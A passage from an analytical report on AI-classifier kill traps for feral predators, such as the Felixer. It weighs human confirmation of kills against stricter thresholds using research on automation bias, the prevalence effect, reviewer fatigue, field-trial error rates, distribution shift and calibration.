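The fieldwork would also take far more labor than the reviewing. If the hypothetical network caught 995 animals a night in ordinary cages, and one worker could reach 50 a day, it would need 20 workers daily. The ministry recommends having enough trained people available to clear every trap in time if the whole system fails, which would mean 100 people for 5,000 cages. A cage that could kill or release the animal on a remote signal would avoid most of these visits. The animal would also be confined only for as long as the link and the reviewer took, which could be under a minute on a quiet night but, with one reviewer, could exceed an hour for animals caught after dusk.

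Some targets will never enter a cage. When a young cat got into a fenced refuge during the Strzelecki trial, Pedler and colleagues failed to catch it with 210 trap-nights of cage traps, 540 trap-nights of leghold traps, and searches with spotlights and a drone. A Felixer killed it 30 days after they had detected it, on the cat's seventh pass. *Trap-Neuter-Return Activities in Urban Stray Cat Colonies in Australia* cites a study at two forest sites in which trappers caught at most 2.6 feral cats per 100 trap-nights. The Strzelecki Felixers fired at 6.3 cats per 100 trap-nights and perhaps killed about four, since six of the nine collared cats they fired at died. Cat numbers differed between the sites, so the comparison is only rough. Local Matters reports, however, that open cages catch more of the stoats, ferrets and cats that avoid ordinary trap boxes.

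### Confirming fewer kills

An agency could require confirmation only where protected species live. If 500 of the 5,000 devices were in such places, reviewers would receive about 100 proposals a night, or 25 minutes of work, though someone would still have to be on duty. If half the animals left before a reviewer answered, the rule would let 47 or 48 more targets escape each night, compared with 475 if it applied everywhere. But these predators would live beside the rarest birds, so each would do more harm than an average one. Reviewers would also not prevent the 40 or so wrong kills elsewhere.

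Running fewer devices would lose more kills. Cutting the network from 5,000 devices to 1,000 would reduce reviewing to 50 minutes a night, but as many as 760 more targets would survive. The loss would be smaller if some of them later met a remaining device, or if the operator kept the best sites. In one part of the Strzelecki trial, Felixers on tracks beside fences fired at 10.5 cats per 100 trap-nights, compared with 2.0 for those on tracks away from fences. At those rates, a manager with equal numbers of each could halve the network by removing the devices away from fences and lose only 16% of the firings.

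### Where confirmation is practicable

People can confirm each kill where a trap holds the animal without much distress, a picture reaches a reviewer within a minute or two, and someone can get to the trap if the link fails. There also have to be enough reviewers for the busiest hour. These conditions are easiest to meet with a few dozen traps near a village, or on an island where a single rat has arrived and the next capture matters more than the number of animals caught each night. Landowners who watch pig traps by video and close them remotely already work in roughly this way.

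People cannot practicably confirm each Felixer kill, however many staff are available. For baited kill traps, it depends on whether targets stay within reach long enough for a reviewer to respond. The operator can check this by running the trap in recording-only mode to measure how long animals stay, and comparing that with the time a test message takes to reach a reviewer and return. If most stoats leave before a reply would arrive, the agency has to choose whether to hold them, let them go or approve the trap in advance.

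## Whether reviewers catch the device's mistakes

A reviewer with a clear picture and enough time can still approve a wrong kill. People can approve proposals without properly checking them for at least three reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, despite evidence that the machine is wrong. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. Fatigue makes people less accurate the longer they work. An agency needs to know which cause is at work, because a rest break will not help a reviewer who trusts the device too much.

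The important figure is the share of the device's wrong proposals that a reviewer refuses. Overall accuracy does not show this. In the hypothetical network, 950 of the 995 proposals each night are right, so a reviewer who approved all of them without looking would be right 95% of the time and catch none of the 45 mistakes.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of a device's mistakes people catch when they approve the killing of animals. The nearest evidence comes from flight simulators, hospitals, baggage screening and a simulated drone war, and from research on how well people identify animals in photographs.

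### Following the machine

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students followed a moving circle with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong, and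 they even underestimated the aid's reliability.

The aid's wrong instructions resemble a trap's wrong proposals more closely than its silences do, because a reviewer never sees the animals that the device lets pass. Despite the aid's errors, students with it responded correctly to more events overall than students without it (88.67 compared with 83.68). The students also had to keep working the joystick, whereas a reviewer can give each picture full attention.

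Radiologists make similar errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

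More recent studies suggest that the effect is often smaller when experts do their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but they switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

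Experience may even remove the bias for some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune to the bias.

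People can also make too little use of good advice. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists on 24 classifications each. When the dermatologists could revise their answers with AI support, their accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%, increasing by 3% with correct advice and falling by 7% with incorrect advice. By contrast, participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, mostly nursing staff, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less.

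A reviewer who distrusts the device will reject correct proposals and let predators go. This may happen most after a well-publicized mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who saw an algorithm make errors became averse to it, even when it outperformed humans. A volunteer who hears that a trap has killed a kea might start rejecting proposals to kill stoats.

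### Deciding whether to kill

The closest experiment to approving kills is a simulation of drone warfare against people, which Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. It had 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Each participant saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

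When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online, even though it had told them it could be wrong. In cases of disagreement, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. They seem to have taken the task seriously, since they were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies.

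High stakes therefore did not stop people from deferring to a machine. But Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task uncertain, and participants could not check their memory against anything. A trap reviewer can look for a tail or a beak in the picture on the screen, so the experiment is a better guide to how reviewers judge dark, blurred images than clear ones.

### Missing what is rare

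In most research on the prevalence effect, people search a picture for something, such as a weapon in a bag. A reviewer of kills has to find the rare non-target animal among the device's proposed kills.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to the low prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of pictures that contained the item from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the items, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which experts were also affected, missing 30% of cancers in a clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common in the set.

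Extremely rare things can be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one of the network's 995 nightly proposals were a kea, kea would make up about 0.1% of proposals and fall into the rarest group, even though 4.5% of all proposals are wrong.

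*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, the item appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, close to the network's share of wrong proposals. When the item was rare, people were much more reluctant to say they had found it, but their ability to distinguish it from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect could be smaller than the average.

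Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues use, measures ability and reluctance separately. Ability, called d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong proposals a trap reviewer refuses, F is the share of right proposals the reviewer refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who refuses 90% of wrong proposals and 2% of right ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3.

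Suppose this reviewer becomes more reluctant to refuse and catches only 40% of the wrong proposals. If d′ is unchanged, the reviewer would refuse only about one right proposal every six nights, and encouragement to refuse more readily could restore the original performance. By contrast, a reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong proposals but still refuses 2% of the right ones has a d′ of only 1.8. To catch 90%, this second reviewer would have to refuse about 30% of the right proposals, sparing about 290 targets a night. An agency should therefore check how often a reviewer refuses both wrong and right proposals before deciding whether the reviewer needs encouragement, or needs training and better pictures.

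Many of these experiments involve searching a crowded image, whereas a trap picture usually has one animal near the centre. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, used a task closer to reviewing trap pictures. They showed 25 novices and 21 medical professionals one white blood cell at a time, for two seconds, and asked whether it was a blast cell, which can be a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to report one if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Without this feedback, neither group changed significantly.

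Telling reviewers after each proposal whether they were right could therefore make them worse at spotting non-targets, because the feedback would mostly confirm that approving was correct. But withholding feedback may not be enough to prevent this. Lyu and colleagues note that experts who already know a condition is rare can show the prevalence effect without feedback, and trap reviewers would soon learn that most proposals are right.

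Because of this effect, a more accurate classifier, which makes wrong proposals rarer, may also make the reviewer less likely to notice them. As trapping reduces the number of predators, wrong proposals make up a larger share of the total, so the reviewer has more reason to expect them and may be more likely to notice them.

Reviewers may miss some of the device's mistakes because they respond too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when the item they are searching for is rare, and that they miss far fewer of these items when they can correct their answers. A trap that holds the animal could give the reviewer a few seconds to cancel an approval.

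### Getting tired

The evidence on fatigue is less direct. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists correctly cleared fewer healthy cases in the late morning than in the early morning, but tiredness is only one possible reason. The additional errors were false alarms, so if trap reviewers changed in the same way, they would reject more correct proposals and spare more target animals rather than approve more wrong kills.

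Sorting animal pictures can itself be tiring. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* warns that a researcher who goes through hundreds or thousands of photographs may miss species or click on the wrong answer. The network's 995 nightly proposals are within that range.

Fatigue might also strengthen automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied more on AI advice under time pressure, perhaps to reduce mental effort, and tired reviewers might do the same. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a paper on people searching for undersea threats, argues that researchers need to consider together how automation behaves, how operators use it and how well operators think they are doing. Reviewers may not notice that their accuracy has dropped, so an agency shouldn't rely on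 them to ask for a break.

### Recognizing animals in photographs

A reviewer who avoids all these problems still has to recognize the animal. In Snapshot Serengeti, where volunteers label camera-trap pictures of African wildlife, individual volunteers were about 85% accurate, according to *A generalized approach*. Several volunteers' combined answers matched the experts' consensus 97.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for a single expert's answers.

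Similar species are much harder to distinguish. *Linking camera‐trap data to taxonomy* cites work by Meek and colleagues in which experts were only 44.5% accurate with small and medium-sized mammals where similar species lived together. In *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018) asked licensed great crested newt surveyors to sort photographs of native and non-native newts. They all identified the native species, but agreement among them was low, and their accuracy did not depend on experience.

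After another team found that experts disagreed about photographs of Canada lynx and bobcats, Thornton, King and colleagues (2019) replied in *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts* that even non-experts can identify such species very consistently with some training and several images. Consistent reviewers can still agree on the wrong animal, but a trap that takes a series of images should send the reviewer more than one.

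These figures may not apply at night, when reviewers would do much of their work. Infrared pictures have no colour, so a reviewer must rely on shape, size and markings. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* also indicates that results from one camera or habitat may not hold in another. An agency should test its reviewers on night pictures from its own devices.

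The reviewer's task is easier than the volunteers' in one way, because deciding whether an animal is a stoat takes less knowledge than naming any species that might appear. But the wrong proposals come from pictures that misled the classifier, and many of these may mislead people too. A reviewer who is 97% accurate on ordinary pictures could do much worse on black possums that look like black cats. Reviewers would do better with mistakes that only a machine would make, such as taking the husky in the snow for a wolf.

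Combining reviewers' answers helps if they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. With five reviewers, it would be right 97% of the time. But all five might make the same mistake on a blurred picture. The extra reviewers would also add labour and probably delay.

Experts judged 0.8% of the Serengeti pictures in one set impossible to identify. These pictures accounted for 36% of the volunteers' overall error because the website had no button for saying so. A trap reviewer should have an "unsure" button, and pressing it should count as refusing the kill.

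### A reviewer or a stricter threshold

An agency that wants fewer wrong kills can add a reviewer or raise the threshold. Suppose that at a stricter threshold the hypothetical network fires on 80% of targets and 0.05% of non-targets. That non-target rate is half the one assumed earlier for the stricter threshold, so this is a somewhat better classifier. Both reviewers in the table refuse 2% of correct proposals, and they work at the original threshold except in the last row.

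| Arrangement | Targets killed per night | Non-targets killed per night |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, no reviewer | 950 | 45 |
| Reviewer who catches 90% of wrong proposals | 931 | 4.5 |
| Reviewer who catches 40% of wrong proposals | 931 | 27 |
| Stricter threshold, no reviewer | 800 | 4.5 |
| Stricter threshold and the 40% reviewer | 784 | 2.7 |

Using a reviewer who catches 90% of the device's mistakes is clearly better than using the stricter threshold, because the network kills 131 more targets and no more non-targets. With a reviewer who catches 40%, the network also kills 131 more targets, but it kills 22.5 more non-targets, which is an improvement only if a wrong kill is less than 5.8 times as bad as a missed target. Very experienced radiologists were right on 45.5% of mammograms when the suggestion they saw was wrong, so 40% is plausible for a difficult task, though it may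 be too low for clear pictures of animals.

If a wrong kill is W times as bad as a missed target, a reviewer does better than the stricter threshold when they catch more than 0.9 − 131/(45 × W) of the wrong proposals.

| How many times as bad a wrong kill is (W) | Share of wrong proposals the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 100 | 87% |

The more a wrong kill matters, the better the reviewer has to be, because a device with a loose threshold and a mediocre reviewer kills more rare animals than a device with a strict threshold. Protecting rare animals is nonetheless the usual reason for wanting a person to check.

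The agency can also combine the stricter threshold with a reviewer who catches 40% of the device's mistakes. Compared with the threshold alone, this saves 1.8 more non-targets a night but spares 16 targets. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, adding the reviewer is worthwhile if a wrong kill is at least nine times as bad as a missed target. But only about one proposal in 180 would then be wrong, so the prevalence effect might lower the catch rate further. If the reviewer caught only 10% of mistakes, a wrong kill would have to be about 36 times as bad for this to be worthwhile.

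These results depend on the stricter threshold removing nine-tenths of the wrong kills, which it could do if most wrong proposals scored only slightly above the original threshold. Wrong kills of pet cats would remain unless a reviewer spotted the collar. A reviewer is therefore most useful for mistakes that the device makes with high confidence and a person can easily see. A stricter threshold is likely to help more with animals that confuse both the device and the reviewer.

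### Judging the picture first

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers identify the animal before they see the device's answer, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, all participants judged first, and most still reversed their answers when the robot disagreed. But the same paper cites an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust.

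A trap can avoid the problem by never showing reviewers the device's answer. The reviewer would name the animal, and the device would kill only if the name matched an approved species. But reviewers know that the device sends them only the animals it has classified as targets, so the request itself suggests that the animal is a target. The agency could weaken that suggestion by mixing in pictures of other animals.

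### Planting test pictures

Mixing in pictures with known answers might also reduce the prevalence effect. Airport screening software already does this by adding weapons to the images of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 students, planted cases with feedback raised the share of rare letters they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

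In another experiment, when all the planted cases contained the same one of the two letters students were looking for, students got no better at finding the other. Test pictures would therefore need to include every protected species, not just the common ones. Eye tracking suggested that planted cases worked by guiding attention to the right part of the display. Trap reviewers may benefit less, because a picture with one animal in the middle requires little searching.

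Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier team tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. The only one that increased detection was short runs of searches in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

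The agency can use planted pictures to measure reviewers' performance even if the pictures do not improve it. To raise the share of non-targets in the network's queue from 4.5% to 20%, the agency would need to add about 193 pictures a night, which would take reviewers about 48 minutes at 15 seconds each. If reviewers caught 90% of the planted pictures, one night's results would estimate the catch rate to within about four percentage points. The planted pictures would have to be as difficult as the device's real mistakes, or the estimate would be too high. The agency should also send them at quiet times, so that no trapped animal has to wait while a reviewer checks a test picture.

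### Limiting shifts and adding people

Shift limits are sensible if accuracy falls over a night, but the research on radiologists and undersea searches does not show how long a trap reviewer's shift should be. Planted pictures could help set the limit. Becker and colleagues suggest that such pictures would show when a person's performance dips and a break is needed. An agency could compare catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift, and shorten the shift if the rate was lower in the last hours.

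A second reviewer does not necessarily help. In an experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared people who worked alone with pairs who monitored the same display, and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The Serengeti volunteers' combined answers, however, were more accurate than single answers. Two trap reviewers should therefore probably decide without seeing each other's answers.

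The same experiment tested training and reminders. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid had no significant effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction. But students taught about automation bias followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This training is cheap enough to give every reviewer, but students who received it still followed more than two-fifths of the wrong instructions.

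### Asking for a reason

Requiring a reason might make reviewers think before they answer, but it could also discourage them from refusing. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. People who had to enter the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than people who did not have to. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, which suggests that an agency should not recruit only AI enthusiasts.

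The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias. If a trap reviewer can approve with one tap but must type an explanation to refuse, the system will encourage wrong kills. An agency that wants reasons should ask for them with both answers, for example by having the reviewer select the visible feature that identifies the animal. Where a wrong kill is much worse than a missed target, the agency could make refusal easier by asking for a reason only with approvals, although hurried reviewers might then spare too many stoats.

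## Whether a threshold set in advance holds up in the field

An agency that approves a device in advance relies on it to make about as few mistakes in the field as it made in testing. Fatigue does not affect a fixed threshold as it does human reviewers, but the animals, the light and the software can all change after approval. Most of the published field evidence on devices that select which animals to kill concerns the Felixer.

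### The Felixer trials

Read and colleagues carried out the first field test, at five sites in South Australia ranging from desert to farmland. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* describes a later trial in a fenced desert paddock. *Felixer™ grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest* (Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the Western Australian trials, and Pedler and colleagues cover the Strzelecki Desert. Rickards, Read and colleagues tested the device in recording-only mode, mainly in Tasmania, in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (2022).

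| Trial | Scale | Cat passes treated as targets | Other passes treated as targets | Effect on cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, five sites | Four devices per site, 50 to 120 days | 82% of 66 | 42 of about 1,260 | Not measured |
| Fenced paddock, South Australia | 20 devices, 41 days | 77% of 43 | 0 of 1,024 | Numbers fell by nearly two-thirds |
| Tasmania and New South Wales | 12 sites, recording only | 48% | 23.1% of 528 Tasmanian devil passes; 12% of 25 wombat passes | None, because the devices did not fire |
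| Jarrah forest, Western Australia | Up to eight devices, four trials of 10 to 15 weeks | 31% (conservative), 42% (standard) | 0.02% and 0.7% of detections | Significant fall at one site of four |
| Strzelecki Desert, New South Wales | Up to nine devices, 30 months | 26% of 1,144 | 11 of about 16,280, including vehicles and moving plants | Less activity than in a neighbouring area |

The 42 mistakes in the first trial involved 21 tammar wallabies, 11 poultry, eight kangaroos and two dogs. Most of the wallaby mistakes came from a single installation. The software was working as designed, but nobody had cleared the ground properly, and a rock was blocking the low beam that would normally have ruled wallabies out.

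Felixers reduced cat numbers most clearly where new cats could not get in. In the fenced paddock, the estimated population fell from 48 to 17, while cat tracks in a neighbouring paddock without Felixers stayed at about eight per kilometre. In the Strzelecki Desert, cameras recorded 19.1 cats per 100 camera-nights in the area with Felixers and 45.7 in the area without them. That comparison is weaker because there was only one area of each kind, and the two may have differed in other ways.

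The results from Tasmania are the most worrying. The device treated nearly a quarter of passes by Tasmanian devils, an endangered species, as targets. The earlier mainland trials could not have revealed this problem, because no devils had walked past the devices. The researchers had expected the device to mistake quolls for targets, because they are about as big as cats. It did so in only one of 507 spotted-tailed quoll passes and none of 154 eastern quoll passes, probably because quolls have shorter legs and a different gait.

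Tasmania responded by restricting where people may use the Felixer. The Tasmanian Greens' *Primary Industries* quotes an official as saying that the state permits the device only on offshore islands without native species that it could misidentify as cats. He listed devils, wombats and spotted-tailed quolls, although the trial had found almost no mistakes with quolls.

The harm from a wrong firing also varies from place to place. Wayne and colleagues, working in Western Australia, calculate that the wallabies and kangaroos their devices misidentified, including tammar wallabies, would need more than seven 8-milligram doses to be in danger. Read and colleagues, working in South Australia, list the lethal dose for a tammar wallaby as less than a third of a 12-milligram cartridge. Western Australian animals may tolerate more because they evolved alongside plants that contain the poison. Kangaroo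 species differ too. By the figures Rickards and colleagues use, a full 8-milligram cartridge would kill half of the 28-kilogram eastern grey kangaroos that received it, whereas Pedler and colleagues estimate that a female red kangaroo would need ten cartridges. Few of these animals would lick off the whole dose, but whoever authorizes a device still cannot simply copy the safety margin from another region.

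### Who ran and paid for the trials

The Felixer's inventor, John Read, took part in four of the five sets of trials and led the first. His company, Ecological Horizons, held the patent and supported the device's development, as did governments, conservation groups and other companies. The paddock trial had no specific funding. Its authors, including Read, declared no conflicts of interest, although he had directed the traps' manufacture.

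A grant from the environmental group Greening Australia and a crowdfunding campaign paid for the Tasmanian work. State bodies, the University of New South Wales and its donors funded the Strzelecki trial. Two of that trial's authors, Read and Katherine Moseby, declared that they held shares in Thylation, and neither collected or analysed the data. The federal government funded the jarrah forest trials, whose authors worked for the state's conservation department or for South West NRM, a regional environmental body.

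These connections are a reason for caution, but there is no obvious sign that they led anyone to hide bad results. Read co-authored the Tasmanian study, which reported the highest error rate for a native species. The jarrah forest study, which had no author from the company, reported low rates.

### The versions with AI cameras

The AI-camera Felixers in the Strzelecki Desert made no wrong firings in 601 trap-nights, but this is weak evidence that they are better than the older units. The older units had fired at 0.41% of kangaroos on their conservative setting, and the totals that Pedler and colleagues give imply that at most about 170 kangaroos passed the AI units. At that rate, the AI units would have had about an even chance of firing at none of them.

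Page, who heads South West NRM, reports in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that Western Australia's conservation department has since finished a larger trial. The department ran AI units in the south-western forests for just over 12 months in 2025 and 2026, and cat activity fell. It is still analysing the data, and Page gives no count of wrong firings. Page also says the earlier jarrah forest trials cut cat activity by up to 49%, but the fall was statistically significant at only one of the four sites.

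Tasmanian devils will be a harder test. The Cradle Coast Authority's *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat* describes a federally funded project (2024 to 2026) to train the AI to recognize devils so that the state might lift its restrictions. Until someone publishes error rates for devils, the older result of 23.1% is the best available indication of the risk, though it comes from devices without the AI camera.

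### Why accuracy falls at a new site

A classifier can do well in tests and badly in the field because the conditions it is used in differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, traces the best-known demonstration to Beery, Van Horn and Perona in 2018. They showed that camera-trap classifiers score much higher on new pictures from familiar cameras than on pictures from unfamiliar places. A fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background, and the classifier learns to use it. If most of the cats in the training pictures walked past one fence, the classifier learns to treat that fence as evidence of a cat.

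Classifiers can lose much of their accuracy at new locations. Fergus cites a study by Schneider and colleagues, who trained classifiers on 47,279 pictures from Canadian parks. Their best one was right 95.6% of the time at the training locations and 68.7% at new ones. The same thing happens with sound. AUT's *Teaching Ai to recognise possum calls* describes two sets of models that seemed equally good on familiar kinds of recordings, but one set gave hundreds of false alarms on unfamiliar forest recordings that contained no possums.

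Newer classifiers are trained on far more pictures, but their accuracy still varies greatly between sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on many kinds of organism, at 546 camera traps. It was more than 90% accurate at 161 traps, but only 50% to 80% accurate at another 162. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the researchers gave it the species to expect at each site and assessed the rarest species separately.

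Retraining on local pictures can help, and it now takes little data or computing time. Fergus adapted a French classifier to British wildlife and tested it on 20,212 pictures. The adapted version gave the right species, or correctly reported an empty picture, 88.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 59.0% for two large general classifiers. Much of the difference arose because the general classifiers often gave broader labels. When Fergus accepted those labels, the newer of the French classifiers reached 91.4%, slightly above the adapted one. But the label "squirrel" is not specific enough to trigger a grey squirrel trap safely where protected red squirrels also live. Adapting the classifier with only a tenth of the training pictures, about 150 per category, gave similar accuracy and took about 22 minutes on one graphics processor.

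A threshold can fail with a new camera as well as in a new place. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) warns that classifiers tend to learn features of the cameras as much as those of the animals, and that cameras with unfamiliar infrared characteristics will probably require retraining. A manufacturer that switches its supplier of night cameras may therefore change the device's error rate even if the threshold stays the same.

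Researchers now build tests that separate these causes. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a set of night-time pictures and videos from Japan, includes one test on a region that was not in the classifier's training data and another on a new camera position within a familiar region. A third compares daytime colour pictures of sika deer with infrared ones, so that only the lighting differs. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that a classifier needs testing at unseen sites before operational use. That work concerns cameras that send alerts, and such testing is more important for a device that kills.

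### What a score of 0.99 means

A score of 0.99 means a 99% chance that the animal is a cat only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the animals to which it gives that score are cats. To check this, a tester sorts pictures into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that the classifier got right. The average gap, weighted by the number of pictures in each band, is the expected calibration error.

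*DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), which describes a classifier for African tropical forests, reports a calibration error of 0.17 on videos from Uganda, meaning that the classifier's confidence scores differed from its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. In most score bands, the classifier was right more often than its scores indicated. A trap with that fault would let many targets go, but it would be safer for other animals than a trap whose scores were too high. However, a kill trap with a strict threshold would fire only on scores in the highest band, which contained just six predictions, too few to show whether those scores were reliable.

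A maker can correct the scores with a method such as temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by a fixed number before converting them into probabilities. The maker chooses the number that makes the scores match how often the classifier is right on a separate set of labelled pictures. A number that works for one forest may not work for another, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes calibration under such changes in the data as still largely under-studied.

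A classifier's calibration can fail at a new site even if cats and wallabies look the same there as at the calibration site. Suppose a maker calibrates a classifier on pictures in which half the animals are cats, so that 99% of the animals scoring 0.99 are cats. That score is then 99 times as common among cats as among other animals. At a site where cats make only one visit in 100, other animals visit 99 times as often as cats, so the two factors cancel out and only half of the animals scoring 0.99 are cats.

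| Share of visits made by cats | Share of animals scoring 0.99 that are cats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

In this example the device still fires on the same share of wallabies. An authorization that limits that share would remain valid, but not one that relied on the score as a probability. A programme that refers doubtful cases to a reviewer would also have to reset its limits for referral at each site, and again as cats became rarer. It could base them on the share of cats among the animals photographed in recording-only mode.

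### What a clean record can prove

A device that has made no mistakes so far may still have a high error rate. If the true rate is p and the visits are independent, the chance of n non-target visits without a wrong firing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a tenth of the Australian limit for the Felixer, a tester therefore needs 3/0.0005, or 6,000, non-target visits without a firing. One wrong firing raises the requirement to about 9,500. At 20 non-target visits a night, a single device would take 300 nights to record 6,000, and eight devices would take about 38.

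| Record with no mistakes | Visits | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except cats, fenced paddock | 1,024 | 0.29% |
| Numbats, jarrah forest trials | 868 | 0.35% |
| Identified animals except cats, fenced paddock | 547 | 0.55% |
| Chuditch (western quolls), jarrah forest trials | 503 | 0.6% |
| Burrowing bettongs, fenced paddock | 165 | 1.8% |
| A rare protected species (invented) | 20 | 14% |
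| Bilbies, fenced paddock | 1 | 95% |

The paddock trial provides good evidence about birds and bettongs but almost none about bilbies, because only one bilby walked past. Even 20 visits would prove little, since a device that fired at one malleefowl in ten would have a 12% chance of not firing during any of them. If malleefowl visited once a month, 20 visits would take 20 months.

Visits are also not fully independent. In the paddock, two of the 20 Felixers recorded 78% of the bird passes, mainly because the same kinds of bird kept standing in front of them. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of visits by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of visits per animal and ρ measures how similar the device's results are across visits by the same animal. If 50 wallabies make 20 visits each and ρ is 0.2, their 1,000 visits count as about 208 independent ones, and the upper bound rises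 from 0.3% to 1.4%.

Testing captive animals is a quick way to record more visits by a rare species. Rickards and colleagues used two wildlife parks for this reason and chose animals of different ages, sizes and sexes. But a park has only a few individuals, and they may walk differently from wild ones. The department also tested the device on captive numbats, so if many of the visits came from them, the numbat figure in the table is probably too low.

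The same arithmetic applies to sites. If a maker tests a device at 30 randomly chosen sites and finds no serious problem at any of them, as many as 10% of all sites could still have one. Even 6,000 visits without a problem in one desert cannot rule out a serious problem in a different environment, such as Tasmania.

### Mistakes that repeat across devices

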